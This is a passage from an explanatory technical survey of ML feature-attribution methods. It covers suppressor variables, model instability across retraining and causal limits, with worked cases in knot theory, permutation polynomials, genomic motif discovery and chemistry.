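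The participants were also members of the public who spent five to eight minutes on the task. Developers have more time and know more about how networks fail. They may also need maps less when they can see whether the predictions are right. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked people whether they would recommend various image classifiers, some defective. These participants relied mainly on the predicted labels, not on the attribution maps. The fraud analysts studied by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who became more confident without becoming more accurate, had a different task, which was to decide cases correctly. Understanding the model helps with that only if it shows analysts when to overrule the model.

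Expert users also have trouble telling from a map what the network is responding to in the places it highlights. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), gives the example of a map that highlights the T-wave, the bump in the trace as the heart resets after each beat. The network might be responding to the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval, a measure of timing that ends with the wave. The map is the same in all three cases, though they mean different things to a cardiologist. Maps for networks retrained on the same data also had an average correlation of only 0.52 with each other. For any one network, though, it is easy to test what the map leaves ambiguous. Someone can change the T-wave's height and position separately, run the network on each version and compare the outputs.

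## Drawing conclusions about the domain

Altering an electrocardiogram and rerunning the network can establish what the network responds to, but not which parts of the heartbeat are related to disease, because a network may use a measurement unrelated to the disease to correct another that is related to it. Attribution scores can therefore mislead people about the domain even when the scores describe the network perfectly. Another network, trained on the same data and just as accurate, might also give different scores.

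### Features that only cancel noise

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a minimal example. Suppose that a measurement x1 equals y − x2, where y is the target and x2 is a disturbance that is independent of y. Knowing x2 alone doesn't help to predict y. But x1 + x2 is exactly y, so the best model is:

- f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2

When y = 1 and x2 = 3, x1 is −2. With a baseline of zero, the contributions are −2 for x1 and +3 for x2. They add up to the output of 1 and describe the model correctly. But x2, which is unrelated to the target, has the larger score, and x1, which carries all the information about the target, has a negative score in a positive case.

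Here x2 is a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues think such variables are common in real data. For example, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would use age to work out whether a reading is high for that patient. Age then gets a score, and a doctor could easily conclude that the disease is more common at some ages than others. In photographs, the background can be a suppressor if it helps the network correct for lighting.

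The noise doesn't have to cancel perfectly. In a second example, y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, x1 is y plus noise with variance 0.8, and x2 is only noise, with variance 0.5. The two noises have a correlation of 0.8. The best estimate of the noise in x1 is x2 multiplied by 0.8 · √0.8 / √0.5, which is about 1.01, so the best linear model subtracts that amount:

- f(x1, x2) = x1 − 1.01·x2

When scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are about 0.70 for x1 and −0.71 for x2, so the suppressor x2 has the larger weight in absolute value even though it is uninformative. Including x2 raises the model's accuracy from about 87% to 97%. The comparison of weights depends on units, since recording x2 in units twice as large would double its weight. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation removes this dependence and gives 0.94 for x1 and 0.50 for x2. By this measure,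 x2 still looks about half as important as x1, the only informative feature.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to have the statistical association property, which means that any feature whose score differs significantly from zero must be statistically associated with the target. They consider this necessary, though not sufficient, for most of the purposes people use attribution for.

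*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that many methods give in the noisy example. The table gives these scores for the input (2, 1), with the average input (0, 0) as the baseline where a method needs one.

| Method | x1 | x2 (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, or Shapley values with the marginal rule | 1.41 | −0.71 |
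| Shapley values with the conditional rule | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error after shuffling the feature) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Rise in squared error after deleting the feature | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Pattern (covariance of the feature with the output) | 0.91 | 0 |

The conditional rule doesn't solve the problem, although it accounts for the correlation between the features. When x2 is added first, it gets no credit, because knowing x2 alone doesn't change the expected output. But adding x2 when x1 is already present does change the expected output. The Shapley value averages the two cases, so x2 still gets a nonzero attribution.

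Haufe and colleagues' list of methods that lack the property also includes LRP, LIME, partial dependence plots (which show the average output as one feature varies) and counterfactual explanations (which give the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision). They also list the deletion test. Deleting a suppressor makes the model less accurate, so a map that highlights the suppressor scores better on the test, and a good faithfulness result does not rule out this mistake. The problem also occurs in simple models, such as the one here, which has only two weights that anyone can read.

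The Pattern method gives x2 exactly zero because it uses the data as well as the model. Across the dataset, x2 rises and falls with the noise in x1, and the model's subtraction removes that noise, leaving the output uncorrelated with x2. Wilming and colleagues found that three other measures also give zero here: marginal plots, a ranking measure called FIRM, and a version of Shapley values that divides up the model's R², the share of the target's variance that it explains. All three account for correlations in the data.

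### Tests on simulated images

The first large simulation used linear models. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that determined the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distracting pattern unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could use the upper right corner to subtract the distraction from the upper left, so the upper right contained suppressors.

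Each method was judged by how often it scored a randomly chosen signal pixel above a randomly chosen pixel without signal. Guessing gives 0.5. LIME and permutation importance levelled off near 0.6, even when the classifiers were almost perfect, while Pattern, FIRM and two extensions of Pattern to neural networks came close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP scored the upper right corner higher than the lower left, which contained signal and no distraction.

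The two neural-network extensions produced maps for single images that looked almost the same as their maps for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image being explained. A method can do well on this benchmark by finding where the signal usually is, without explaining any particular prediction.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved on to non-linear tasks. They hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in images of 64 by 64 pixels, with backgrounds of independent noise, smoothed noise or real photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels correlated, which turns background pixels into suppressors. They compared sixteen attribution methods with random maps and edge detectors, using a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. The popular methods often did not perform significantly better than these baselines, and maps could differ greatly between types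 of network that had learned the same task.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes PatternLocal, which extends the Pattern idea to single predictions of non-linear models. Haufe and colleagues report that it improves results on benchmarks of this kind and has the statistical association property under certain conditions.

### Whether a score for a suppressor is a mistake

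An obvious objection is that the model does use x2, since changing x2 while holding x1 fixed changes the output, and deleting x2 makes the model worse. On this view, x2 should not get a score of zero. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that a feature can influence a model without being related to the target, and they define one set of features that influence the model and another of features related to the target.

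Haufe and colleagues question what "using" a feature means here. In the noise-free example, the output is always y, so it is statistically independent of x2. If the disturbance x2 changed in the world, x1 would change by the opposite amount and the output would stay the same. The model includes x2 to cancel the disturbance in x1. Similarly, a hiring model could have a large weight on sex to remove an effect of sex from a biased test score. An auditor who saw only the large weight might mistake this correction for bias.

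Both sides are right, because they are answering different questions. A developer who wants to know which sensors the model needs should want x2 to have a score, but a scientist who wants to know which measurements are related to the disease should not. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) also distinguishes between a feature being related to the target on its own and adding information when other features are already known, and argues that no single importance score can show both.

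| Feature | Does the model use it? | Is it related to the target alone? | Does it add information to the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exact copy of a feature the model uses | No | Yes | No |
| One of two features that matter only in combination | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row is a serious problem for the statistical association property. In one of Clark and colleagues' tasks, images in one class have two bright shapes or two dark ones, and images in the other class have one of each. Each shape is equally likely to be bright in both classes, so no single pixel in it is associated with the class. A method that correctly highlights the shapes therefore violates the property as Haufe and colleagues define it. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting a feature as important if they built the task from it, but nobody can do that with real data.

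The property works better as a warning than as a requirement. A researcher should check whether a high-scoring feature is related to the target by itself before treating it as a discovery, which takes only one plot or one correlation. If it isn't, the feature may be a suppressor or part of an interaction, and the score can't show which.

### Many models that fit equally well

Suppressors can mislead even when there is only one best model. When features are correlated, many models may be about equally accurate but rely on different features. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. In the running example, when x2 is always half of x1, the functions x1 and 2·x2 fit the data equally well.

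Training can divide weight arbitrarily between two features that are strongly correlated but not exact duplicates. In a linear model with two equally variable features whose correlation is ρ, estimating the difference between their weights to a given precision takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many examples as it would if they were uncorrelated, or 50 times as many at a correlation of 0.98. With fewer examples, small chance differences in the data or training determine which feature gets the larger weight.

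Caraker and colleagues say that a class of models has the Rashomon property if, for any two features in the same correlated group, one model in the class ranks the first feature higher and another ranks the second higher. They want a ranking to be faithful (it matches each model's own scores), stable (it is the same for every model) and complete (it puts every pair of features in order). "Complete" here has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output. Their proof that no ranking can be all three is short:

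1. By the Rashomon property, some model scores feature j above feature k, and another scores k above j.
2. A complete ranking has to choose, so suppose it puts j above k.
3. A stable ranking must do the same for the second model.
4. A faithful ranking must put k above j for the second model, which is a contradiction.

The proof is correct, and Caraker and colleagues have checked it in Lean, a computer proof checker. But it shows little more than that one list can't describe two models whose rankings differ. It doesn't show that anything is wrong with the scores for either model. How much the result matters depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking in practice.

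### How often retraining changes the ranking

One study trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. It used XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. It ranked each model's features by their average absolute SHAP value and examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. A dataset counted as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority.

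By this definition, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable. The figure was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Part of that increase follows from the definition, because a single unstable pair makes a dataset unstable and datasets with more features have many more pairs. The survey therefore shows that some reversal is common, but not that most of a typical ranking is unreliable.

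Correlation alone doesn't cause two features to swap places in an importance ranking. In a set of loan records, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and always ranked higher. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of tumour cells had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons. Reversals between seeds also require some randomness in training. When XGBoost used all the rows and columns every time, 50 different seeds gave identical rankings, although changing the training data could still reverse them.

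Most of this evidence concerns tree ensembles. Caraker and colleagues report one direct experiment on neural networks, in which they trained 20 small networks on the breast cancer data. They include all 435 pairs of features, correlated or not, and here call a pair "unstable" if its flip rate is above 10%.

| What varied | Unstable pairs | Flip rate, perimeter and area |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost model | 162 (37%) | 48% |
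| Neural network | 380 (87%) | 40% |
| Only the background records KernelSHAP used, for one network | 47 (11%) | 0% |

The last row is a control for KernelSHAP's sampling error, which is too small to explain most of the instability. Some of the instability may come from the test records, because each seed had its own split into training and test data. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the test set for XGBoost, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102.

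One dataset of 569 patients can't show that networks are generally less stable than trees. The same group also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews with five seeds, and found that 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable. But they ranked the words by attention weights, which aren't attribution scores. The differences between the maps of retrained electrocardiogram networks are probably better evidence. These results are a good reason to retrain a network before drawing conclusions from its scores, but they don't reliably show how unstable large networks are.

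### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to train M models with different seeds, compute each feature's importance in each one, and report the average. The predictions don't change, since the extra models serve only to produce the explanation. If the models are independent, the variance of the average is 1/M of the variance for a single model. To get the order of two features right 95% of the time, the number of models needed is about:

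- M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the true average gap between the two features' scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. A pilot run of five models can give rough values for both. If σ equals Δ, three models are enough. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, Δ is only about 0.15σ, and the formula gives 120 models. Averaging 10 models left the flip rate at 45%, and averaging 25 reduced it to 30%. Caraker and colleagues report a rate of zero for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so there was no second average to compare with the first.

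Averaging scores over many models takes more computation and can leave features tied. If two features are interchangeable, their average scores converge to the same value as models are added, and neither should be ranked first. With a finite number of models the averages will never be exactly equal, so the analyst has to decide when to declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues declare one when the average gap is less than 1.96 times its standard error. A tie may mean that the features are equally important, or only that there were too few models to separate them.

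Averaging attributions across retrained models describes the typical outcome of training, but may be wrong about the model in use. In a simulation with five correlated measures of income, 43% of rejected loan applicants would have received a different main reason for their rejection from at least one of 25 models. An applicant is entitled to the reason from the model that rejected them, even if retraining would have changed it. For a scientist, the average is usually better, because a result that changes with the random seed doesn't describe the domain.

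Stable scores can still be misleading, because retraining tests whether a score is an accident of training, not whether the feature has anything to do with the target. In the noisy example there is a single best linear model, so with enough data every retrained model will subtract x2, and averaging the scores from a thousand of them will still give x2 a large score.

### What a causal claim needs

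Even if an association is real and found in every retrained model, the feature may cause the target, the target may cause the feature, or something else may cause both. For example, we learn nothing about horses from the source tag on the horse photographs, although it was strongly associated with horses and would pass the statistical association test.

Two imaginary datasets show why better scores can't settle the matter. In the first, x1 and x2 record whether a person has each of two gene variants, and the disease y occurs in people who have exactly one of them. In the second, x1 is a laboratory machine's reading of whether the person has the disease, and x2 records whether the machine was wired backwards, which reverses the reading. Suppose the two variants are independent and each has a probability of one half, and that the same is true of the disease and the faulty wiring in the second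 dataset. Then both datasets contain the same four combinations in the same proportions, with y = 1 whenever x1 and x2 differ. The best model is therefore the same for both, and so is every attribution score computed from the model and the data. But changing x2 would change who gets the disease in the first dataset, whereas in the second it would change only the machine's reading.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, have a more realistic example. A patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the blood glucose reading is:

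- glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is about 93% if the patient ate 60 grams of carbohydrates, but about 0.5% if the patient ate 110 grams, because breakfast already explains the high reading. A good model therefore lowers its prediction as carbohydrates rise, and conditional Shapley values show a negative relationship. Interpreting this relationship as a claim about health would imply that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

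Glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. The causes are independent in the population but become associated among patients with the same reading. Martin and Haufe's remedy changes how the Shapley calculation treats the features already present. It treats the glucose reading of 140 as set by an outside intervention rather than observed, which cuts the reading's link to both breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast then provides no information about diabetes, so its score is zero.

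This calculation needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others, and it assumes that no hidden variable affects several of them. The graph usually can't be recovered from observational data alone. Even with a graph, the result isn't a causal effect. Glucose keeps a positive score because high readings are associated with diabetes, but in this example diabetes raises glucose. Lowering the reading would change the model's prediction but not the disease. Haufe and colleagues give the same warning about advice to change an input in order to change an outcome, because treating a symptom may change the model's prediction without helping the patient.

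A causal claim needs either an experiment that changes the feature in the world and measures the target, or a causal graph with good independent support and data on the common causes it contains. Attribution can help researchers choose which features to test. The gene rankings that Chen and colleagues compared were meant as lists of candidates for further experiments. A biologist can change a candidate gene's activity in the laboratory and see whether the cells respond differently to the drug.

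## Learning about a domain: three worked cases

Attribution can suggest which parts of a domain to study more closely, so it is most useful where people can check its suggestions another way. Mathematicians can look for a proof or a counterexample, and biologists and chemists can run an experiment. Researchers in all three fields have used attribution scores to reach new results, though some of their ideas failed.

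### Knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent or stretched. Some invariants come from algebra and others from the geometry of the space around the knot. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds. They looked for it between the signature, an algebraic invariant that is always a whole number, and about a dozen geometric measurements.

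They trained a network with three layers of 300 units to predict the signature from the measurements. On new knots, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for the baseline, and was never off by more than 2. So the geometry contained a lot of information about the signature, but the accuracy didn't show which measurements held it.

To find out, Davies and colleagues computed a score for each measurement:

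- r_i = (1/|X|) · Σ |∂L/∂x_i|

Here X is the set of knots, the sum runs over all of them, and L is the network's loss, or error. A measurement scores highly if small changes to it would often change the error. This is a global measure of sensitivity. Because slopes depend on units, the measurements had to be rescaled first. (The paper says that each was divided by its variance, which would leave the scores dependent on units. Dividing by the standard deviation would not.)

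Davies and colleagues retrained the network ten times, with a new random start and a new split of the data each time, to see how much the scores varied. Three numbers stood out: the longitudinal translation λ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ. A new network given only these three numbers was about as accurate as the original.

Like the retraining test ROAR, training a second network doesn't show what the original network relied on. That doesn't matter much here, because the mathematicians wanted to know whether three measurements of a knot were enough to predict its signature, and the second network showed that they were.

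The next step came from the mathematicians. Imagine a thin tube around the knot. Roughly speaking, μ describes a trip once around the tube, and λ describes a trip once along it. The mathematicians combined them into a single quantity, which they called the natural slope:

- slope = Re(λ/μ)

Re means the real part. If μ = a + bi, the slope is λa/(a² + b²). For example, if λ = 10 and μ = 0.5 + i, the slope is 5/1.25 = 4. Geometrically, a path that leaves a loop around the tube at right angles will eventually meet that loop again, having gone once along the knot minus some number of turns around the tube. The slope is that number of turns, which needn't be whole.

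The signature was roughly half the slope. A linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature correctly 78% of the time, the same as the original network with all the measurements. A plot of signature against slope showed a clear straight-line trend, so the slope itself is related to the signature and is not just a suppressor variable.

### A conjecture that failed

Davies and colleagues then conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is limited by the knot's volume, another geometric invariant. Writing σ for the signature, they proposed that some constants c1 and c2 satisfy this for every hyperbolic knot (a large class that includes most knots):

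- |2σ − slope| < c1 · volume + c2

Several large datasets supported the conjecture, including one of about 1.7 million knots and another of about a million random knots. But a claim about every knot can be false even if it holds for millions of typical ones, so the mathematicians looked for counterexamples. They found some among about 36,000 knots that they built from braids. To make each knot, they chose a pattern of repeated twists among four to six strands, repeated the whole pattern up to ten times and joined the ends.

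The corrected version adds the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. The mathematicians proved that there is a constant c for which every hyperbolic knot satisfies:

- |2σ − slope| ≤ c · volume / (injectivity radius)³

The injectivity radius had one of the highest attribution scores after the first three numbers, so the scores may have helped with the correction too. The radius is rarely very small in practice, which explains why the first conjecture looked right on ordinary knots. Davies and colleagues found from their data that c is at least 0.23392, and they think it may be no more than 0.3.

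### How much the network contributed

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) argued that the network's part in this was small. He divided the project into eleven steps and found machine learning in only two: training the network to predict the signature, and narrowing the measurements down to three. The mathematicians chose the original measurements, invented the slope and its formula, suspected that the first conjecture might fail and proved the theorem. Davis also thinks that a problem with twelve inputs and almost three million examples didn't need a network with 200,000 parameters, and that conventional statistics would probably have been enough.

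Davis's account of who did what seems right. The claim about conventional statistics probably is too, though the choice of method would have mattered. The slope isn't a weighted sum of λ, a and b, so an ordinary linear regression on the original measurements could have missed much of the relationship. An ensemble of decision trees would probably have found it, but researchers would still have had to work out which measurements the ensemble relied on. The criticism therefore applies more to deep learning than to attribution.

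Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding intuition", and argues that a teacher doesn't build a student's intuition by reporting that some pattern holds 78% of the time, mostly because of three features. In Davis's view, the network only provided hints about which features seemed important. Attribution can offer a scientist hints of this kind, and in this case they led to a theorem in a heavily studied field.

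### Permutations

Attribution plays a larger role in the paper's second result. A permutation is an ordering of N objects. For certain pairs of permutations, the permutations that lie between them form a graph called a Bruhat interval, with edges joining those that differ by a single swap. Each pair also has a Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomial, which is important in the study of symmetry. In the 1980s, Lusztig and Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which is that the polynomial depends only on the shape of the unlabelled graph.

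The graphs are too large to study by eye; the biggest in the project had 362,880 nodes. Davies and colleagues trained a network that passes information along a graph's edges to predict each coefficient of the polynomial. According to Davis, its accuracy ranged from 63% to 98%, depending on the coefficient. When the network received a smaller part of each graph, chosen with the help of earlier mathematical work, accuracy rose to between 95.6% and 99%.

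The researchers then computed the slope of the loss with respect to the features of each node and kept only the nodes with slopes in the top 1%. They counted how often each kind of swap appeared among the edges between these nodes. Swaps involving the first or last object were more common than in the graphs as a whole, and swaps of neighbouring objects were less common. The map for a single network varied with the random seed, but the overall pattern held across ten retrainings and for cut-offs from the top 5% to the top 0.5%.

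Nobody had expected this pattern, and the network's input did not include which swap each edge represented. The pattern led the mathematicians to a way of splitting every interval into a hypercube (a cube generalised to any number of dimensions) and a smaller interval with one fewer object. *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Blundell, Buesing and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the polynomial based on this split.

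The formula did not settle the conjecture, because a graph can usually be split in several such ways and the proof covered only one of them, which can't be identified without the labels. Davies and colleagues conjectured that every split gives the right answer. They checked this by computer on about 3 million intervals for up to seven objects, and on more than 130,000 for eight or nine. If every split does give the right answer, the labels aren't needed, and combinatorial invariance follows for permutations.

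Davis considers this result much more impressive than the knot result, because the inputs were enormous and the attribution revealed something the mathematicians had not expected. But they had designed the network around known methods for computing the polynomials and used their own knowledge to choose which parts of the graphs to try.

### What became of the conjecture

Mathematicians spent the next few years proving special cases. Barkley and Gaetz (2024), in *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals*, studied the hypercube formula for one family of intervals. *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2026) dealt with a single coefficient. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (May 2026) still described the conjecture as open and the hypercube approach as very promising.

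In October 2026, OpenAI released a claimed proof of the combinatorial invariance conjecture, produced by an internal model. Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, note that a stronger version of the conjecture remains open, and they prove some cases of it. They say that two AI models suggested both the statement and the proof of one of their theorems. Caselli and Marietti (2026), in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group*, had nearly finished their work on computing the polynomials from the graphs when the claimed proof appeared. They believe their approach is of interest whether or not that proof is correct, because it gives an algorithm for a family of intervals.

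The manuscript was part of a release of results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, the computer proof checker. By 10 October, four days after the release, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. Earlier in the year, OpenAI (2026) had announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane.

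AI systems can therefore now prove or disprove open conjectures, which the networks of 2021 could not do. Someone with a precise conjecture may do better to ask such a system for a proof than to train a network on examples and study its gradients. The knot project started with only a suspicion that two kinds of invariant were related. Attribution can still help at that earlier stage, though AI can now help in other ways too.

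### From base scores to motifs

In genomics, researchers train networks to predict what a stretch of DNA does in a cell, such as whether a particular protein binds to it. The proteins of most interest are transcription factors, which attach to short DNA patterns called motifs and switch genes on or off. An attribution method scores every base in a sequence, but a biologist wants a list of the motifs the network has learned from thousands of sequences.

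A program called TF-MoDISco, from the developers of DeepLIFT, turns base scores into such a list. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, describe it as clustering short stretches of DNA that have high scores and recur across sequences. It works roughly as follows:

1. Slide a short window along every scored sequence and keep the stretches whose total score is unusually high.
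2. Compare the stretches with one another, shifting them and reversing the strand to find the best match. The comparison uses the scores as well as the letters.
3. Group similar stretches into clusters.
4. Line up the stretches in each cluster and average them, position by position, to get a motif.

The average can show how often each base occurs at a position or how much it contributes to the output. Suppose A occurs at one position in 60% of the stretches but has an average score near zero, while G occurs at the next position in 90% of them and has a high score. The frequencies make both positions look like part of the motif, but the scores suggest the network relies only on the second. Researchers can then compare the motif with databases of known motifs to guess which protein binds there.

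Individual maps contain a lot of noise. Grouping removes much of it, because random errors rarely form the same pattern in hundreds of sequences, but it can't remove an error that occurs in every sequence, such as a network's response to the overall proportion of G and C. Nagai and colleagues say that gradient maps also contain spurious components because of how software represents DNA. Each base is represented by four numbers, one 1 and three 0s. A gradient describes what would happen if those numbers changed slightly, to something like 0.98 of a G and 0.02 of a T, which doesn't correspond to any real DNA. They also say that networks with very good predictions can still have unstable gradients. Researchers have developed corrections for both problems.

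Averaging can also hide the effect of context. Dash and Bornelöv (2025), in *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic*, trained a network on 6.7 million short pieces of DNA, mostly random, and the gene activity each produced in yeast. In silico mutagenesis suggested that the IME1 motif raises activity when it occurs alone, but that activity falls strongly when the UME6 motif is also present. In the test data, 2,177 copies of IME1 occurred alone and 365 occurred with UME6, so an average over all of them would mostly show the first effect. The two motifs can overlap, so some of these pairs may be a single stretch of DNA that matches both. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by moving the motifs apart.

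### A finding confirmed in cells

Krumwiede, Hollaus and colleagues (2026), in *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon*, tested an attribution finding in the laboratory. MORC3 is a human protein that fights viruses, and many viruses disable it. When they do, the cell produces more than 10,000 times as much interferon, a substance that triggers defences against infection. Earlier work had traced this response to a stretch of DNA about 100,000 bases from the interferon gene, but nobody knew which part of it was responsible.

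Most of the stretch is a 192-base sequence repeated about ten times with small variations. Krumwiede and colleagues used Enformer, an existing network that predicts from a DNA sequence how accessible the DNA is to proteins in different cell types. It predicted that this DNA would be accessible in monocytes, a type of immune cell, but not in the other cell types they tried. This matched what they already knew about the interferon response.

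They then ran in silico mutagenesis on the repeated sequence. The bases that mattered formed four copies of a motif recognised by a family of transcription factors called SPI. The researchers found a fifth copy by eye, which the scores had not highlighted. The whole repeated sequence has 45 copies in the standard human genome. The scores also highlighted a motif called MAF, but they did so for other cell types too, so MAF couldn't explain why the response occurs in monocytes.

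The researchers put seven copies of the repeat next to a gene whose activity is easy to measure and inserted them into living cells. The repeats switched the gene on only in cells without MORC3. Replacing all the SPI motifs with random bases removed the effect, so the motifs were necessary. The researchers also placed 35 SPI motifs in a random sequence with no repeats. This sequence also switched the gene on only in cells without MORC3, but more weakly. The motifs were sufficient for the basic effect, but something else in the original strengthens it. Further experiments identified the transcription factor as PU.1, which is plentiful in monocytes.

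A conventional search for known motifs might also have found such a dense cluster. The experiments would then have been just as convincing, because they tested the motifs directly.

In the same study, Krumwiede and colleagues trained further networks on cells with and without MORC3 and applied attribution to other repeated stretches that become more accessible when MORC3 is lost. The scores again pointed to large clusters of motifs, some with as many as 61 copies. But losing MORC3 activated the genes near only one of these other stretches. The networks had learned to predict accessibility, and a motif that makes DNA accessible doesn't necessarily switch on a gene. In *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that scores in plant research show what a model is sensitive to, but not whether a protein binds to the DNA or what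 the DNA does.

### The 2026 audit

Laboratory confirmation of this kind is rare. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, surveyed 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025 that mentioned methods for explaining models. They used a language model to extract the details and checked 100 papers by hand, with 98% agreement. They found that:

- 86% of the papers used only one explanation method;
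- nearly half judged the explanations by looking at them;
- 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested them in the laboratory;
- most reported between one and three successful examples, usually without saying how many others they had examined.

Some of these papers probably used explanations only to check the model and made no new claim about biology, so they needed an experiment less. Showing a few good examples is harder to defend, because almost any method will produce some.

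Zhou and colleagues then tested how well the explanations work. They trained three networks of different designs to predict where five transcription factors bind, and explained the predictions with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how strongly a change at one position affects the model's predictions at others. For more than 88,000 sequences, they also had a database record of the binding motif's position.

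The methods often disagreed. The highest average rank correlation between two methods was 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME, and a few pairs had correlations of about zero. Agreement on the 20 highest-scoring positions is more informative, because the correlations also cover long stretches of sequence that probably don't matter, where the ranking may be mostly noise. Zhou and colleagues measured this agreement by dividing the number of positions in both lists by the number in at least one. The highest score was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. This means the two methods agreed on about two-thirds of each list, since two lists of 20 that share 13 positions score 13/27, or 0.48. Zhou and colleagues misread the score as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions.

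To compare the scores with the known motifs, they found the stretch with the highest total score in each sequence and measured how much of it overlapped the recorded motif. The results for one of the networks, Nucleotide Transformer v3, were:

| Transcription factor | Why they chose it | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | Above 0.5 for every method |
| MAX | Long, clear motif | About 0.2 to 0.4 |
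| GATA1 | Short motif of about six bases | About 0.2 to 0.4, but near 0 for the categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | Binds in regions rich in G and C | Near 0 for every method |
| TBP | Binds in regions rich in A and T | Near 0 for every method |

All five methods would look useful in a paper that showed only CTCF, and useless in one that showed only SP1. The result for MAX is also disappointing, because Zhou and colleagues had included it as an easy case.

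The failures on SP1 and TBP may come from the networks as much as from the attribution methods. Zhou and colleagues compared the binding sites with other regions of the genome that had similar lengths and a similar spread across chromosomes, but they don't mention matching the proportions of the four bases. If SP1's binding sites contained more G and C than the comparison regions, a network could have predicted binding from that difference without learning the motif. A faithful map would then spread its scores across the whole sequence.

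The deletion test results fit this explanation. For SP1 and TBP, masking the highest-scoring bases hardly lowered the output, whichever method chose them. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as showing that no method reliably found the features behind the predictions. But if the evidence is spread over hundreds of bases, masking a few dozen will have little effect even when the scores are right. Retraining the networks with comparison regions that had the same proportions of bases would help to show which interpretation is correct. In either case, a biologist who trusted the maps would look for the binding site in the wrong place.

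Zhou and colleagues recommend seven practices, in increasing order of effort:

1. Use at least three methods of different types and report how far they agree.
2. Compare the scores with random ones and with scores for shuffled sequences.
3. Decide how to measure success before looking at the explanations.
4. Report results for all the test sequences, not a few examples.
5. Test faithfulness by masking or keeping the top positions, and compare the results with random choices.
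6. Repeat the tests for different kinds of sequence and levels of confidence.
7. For laboratory tests, choose targets from across the whole range of scores, register them in advance and report the failures.

They also say that researchers should stop if the methods strongly disagree. That seems too strict, because methods can disagree when they measure different things, and an experiment can show that one of them was right. Krumwiede and colleagues used a single method to find the SPI motifs, and their result is convincing because experiments in cells supported it. The advice makes more sense for a study that won't include an experiment.

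### An accurate model with the wrong chemistry

A common task in chemistry is to predict whether a molecule will bind to a protein. If a network does this well, chemists would like to know which parts of the molecule are responsible, since that could help them design better drugs. *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2019) tested whether integrated gradients could identify those parts.

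Nobody fully knows what makes real molecules bind, so the researchers made up rules based on the presence or absence of certain chemical groups and used them to label real molecules as binding or not. Networks trained on these labels could be perfectly accurate on new molecules, but for some of the rules, the attribution scores pointed to the wrong atoms.

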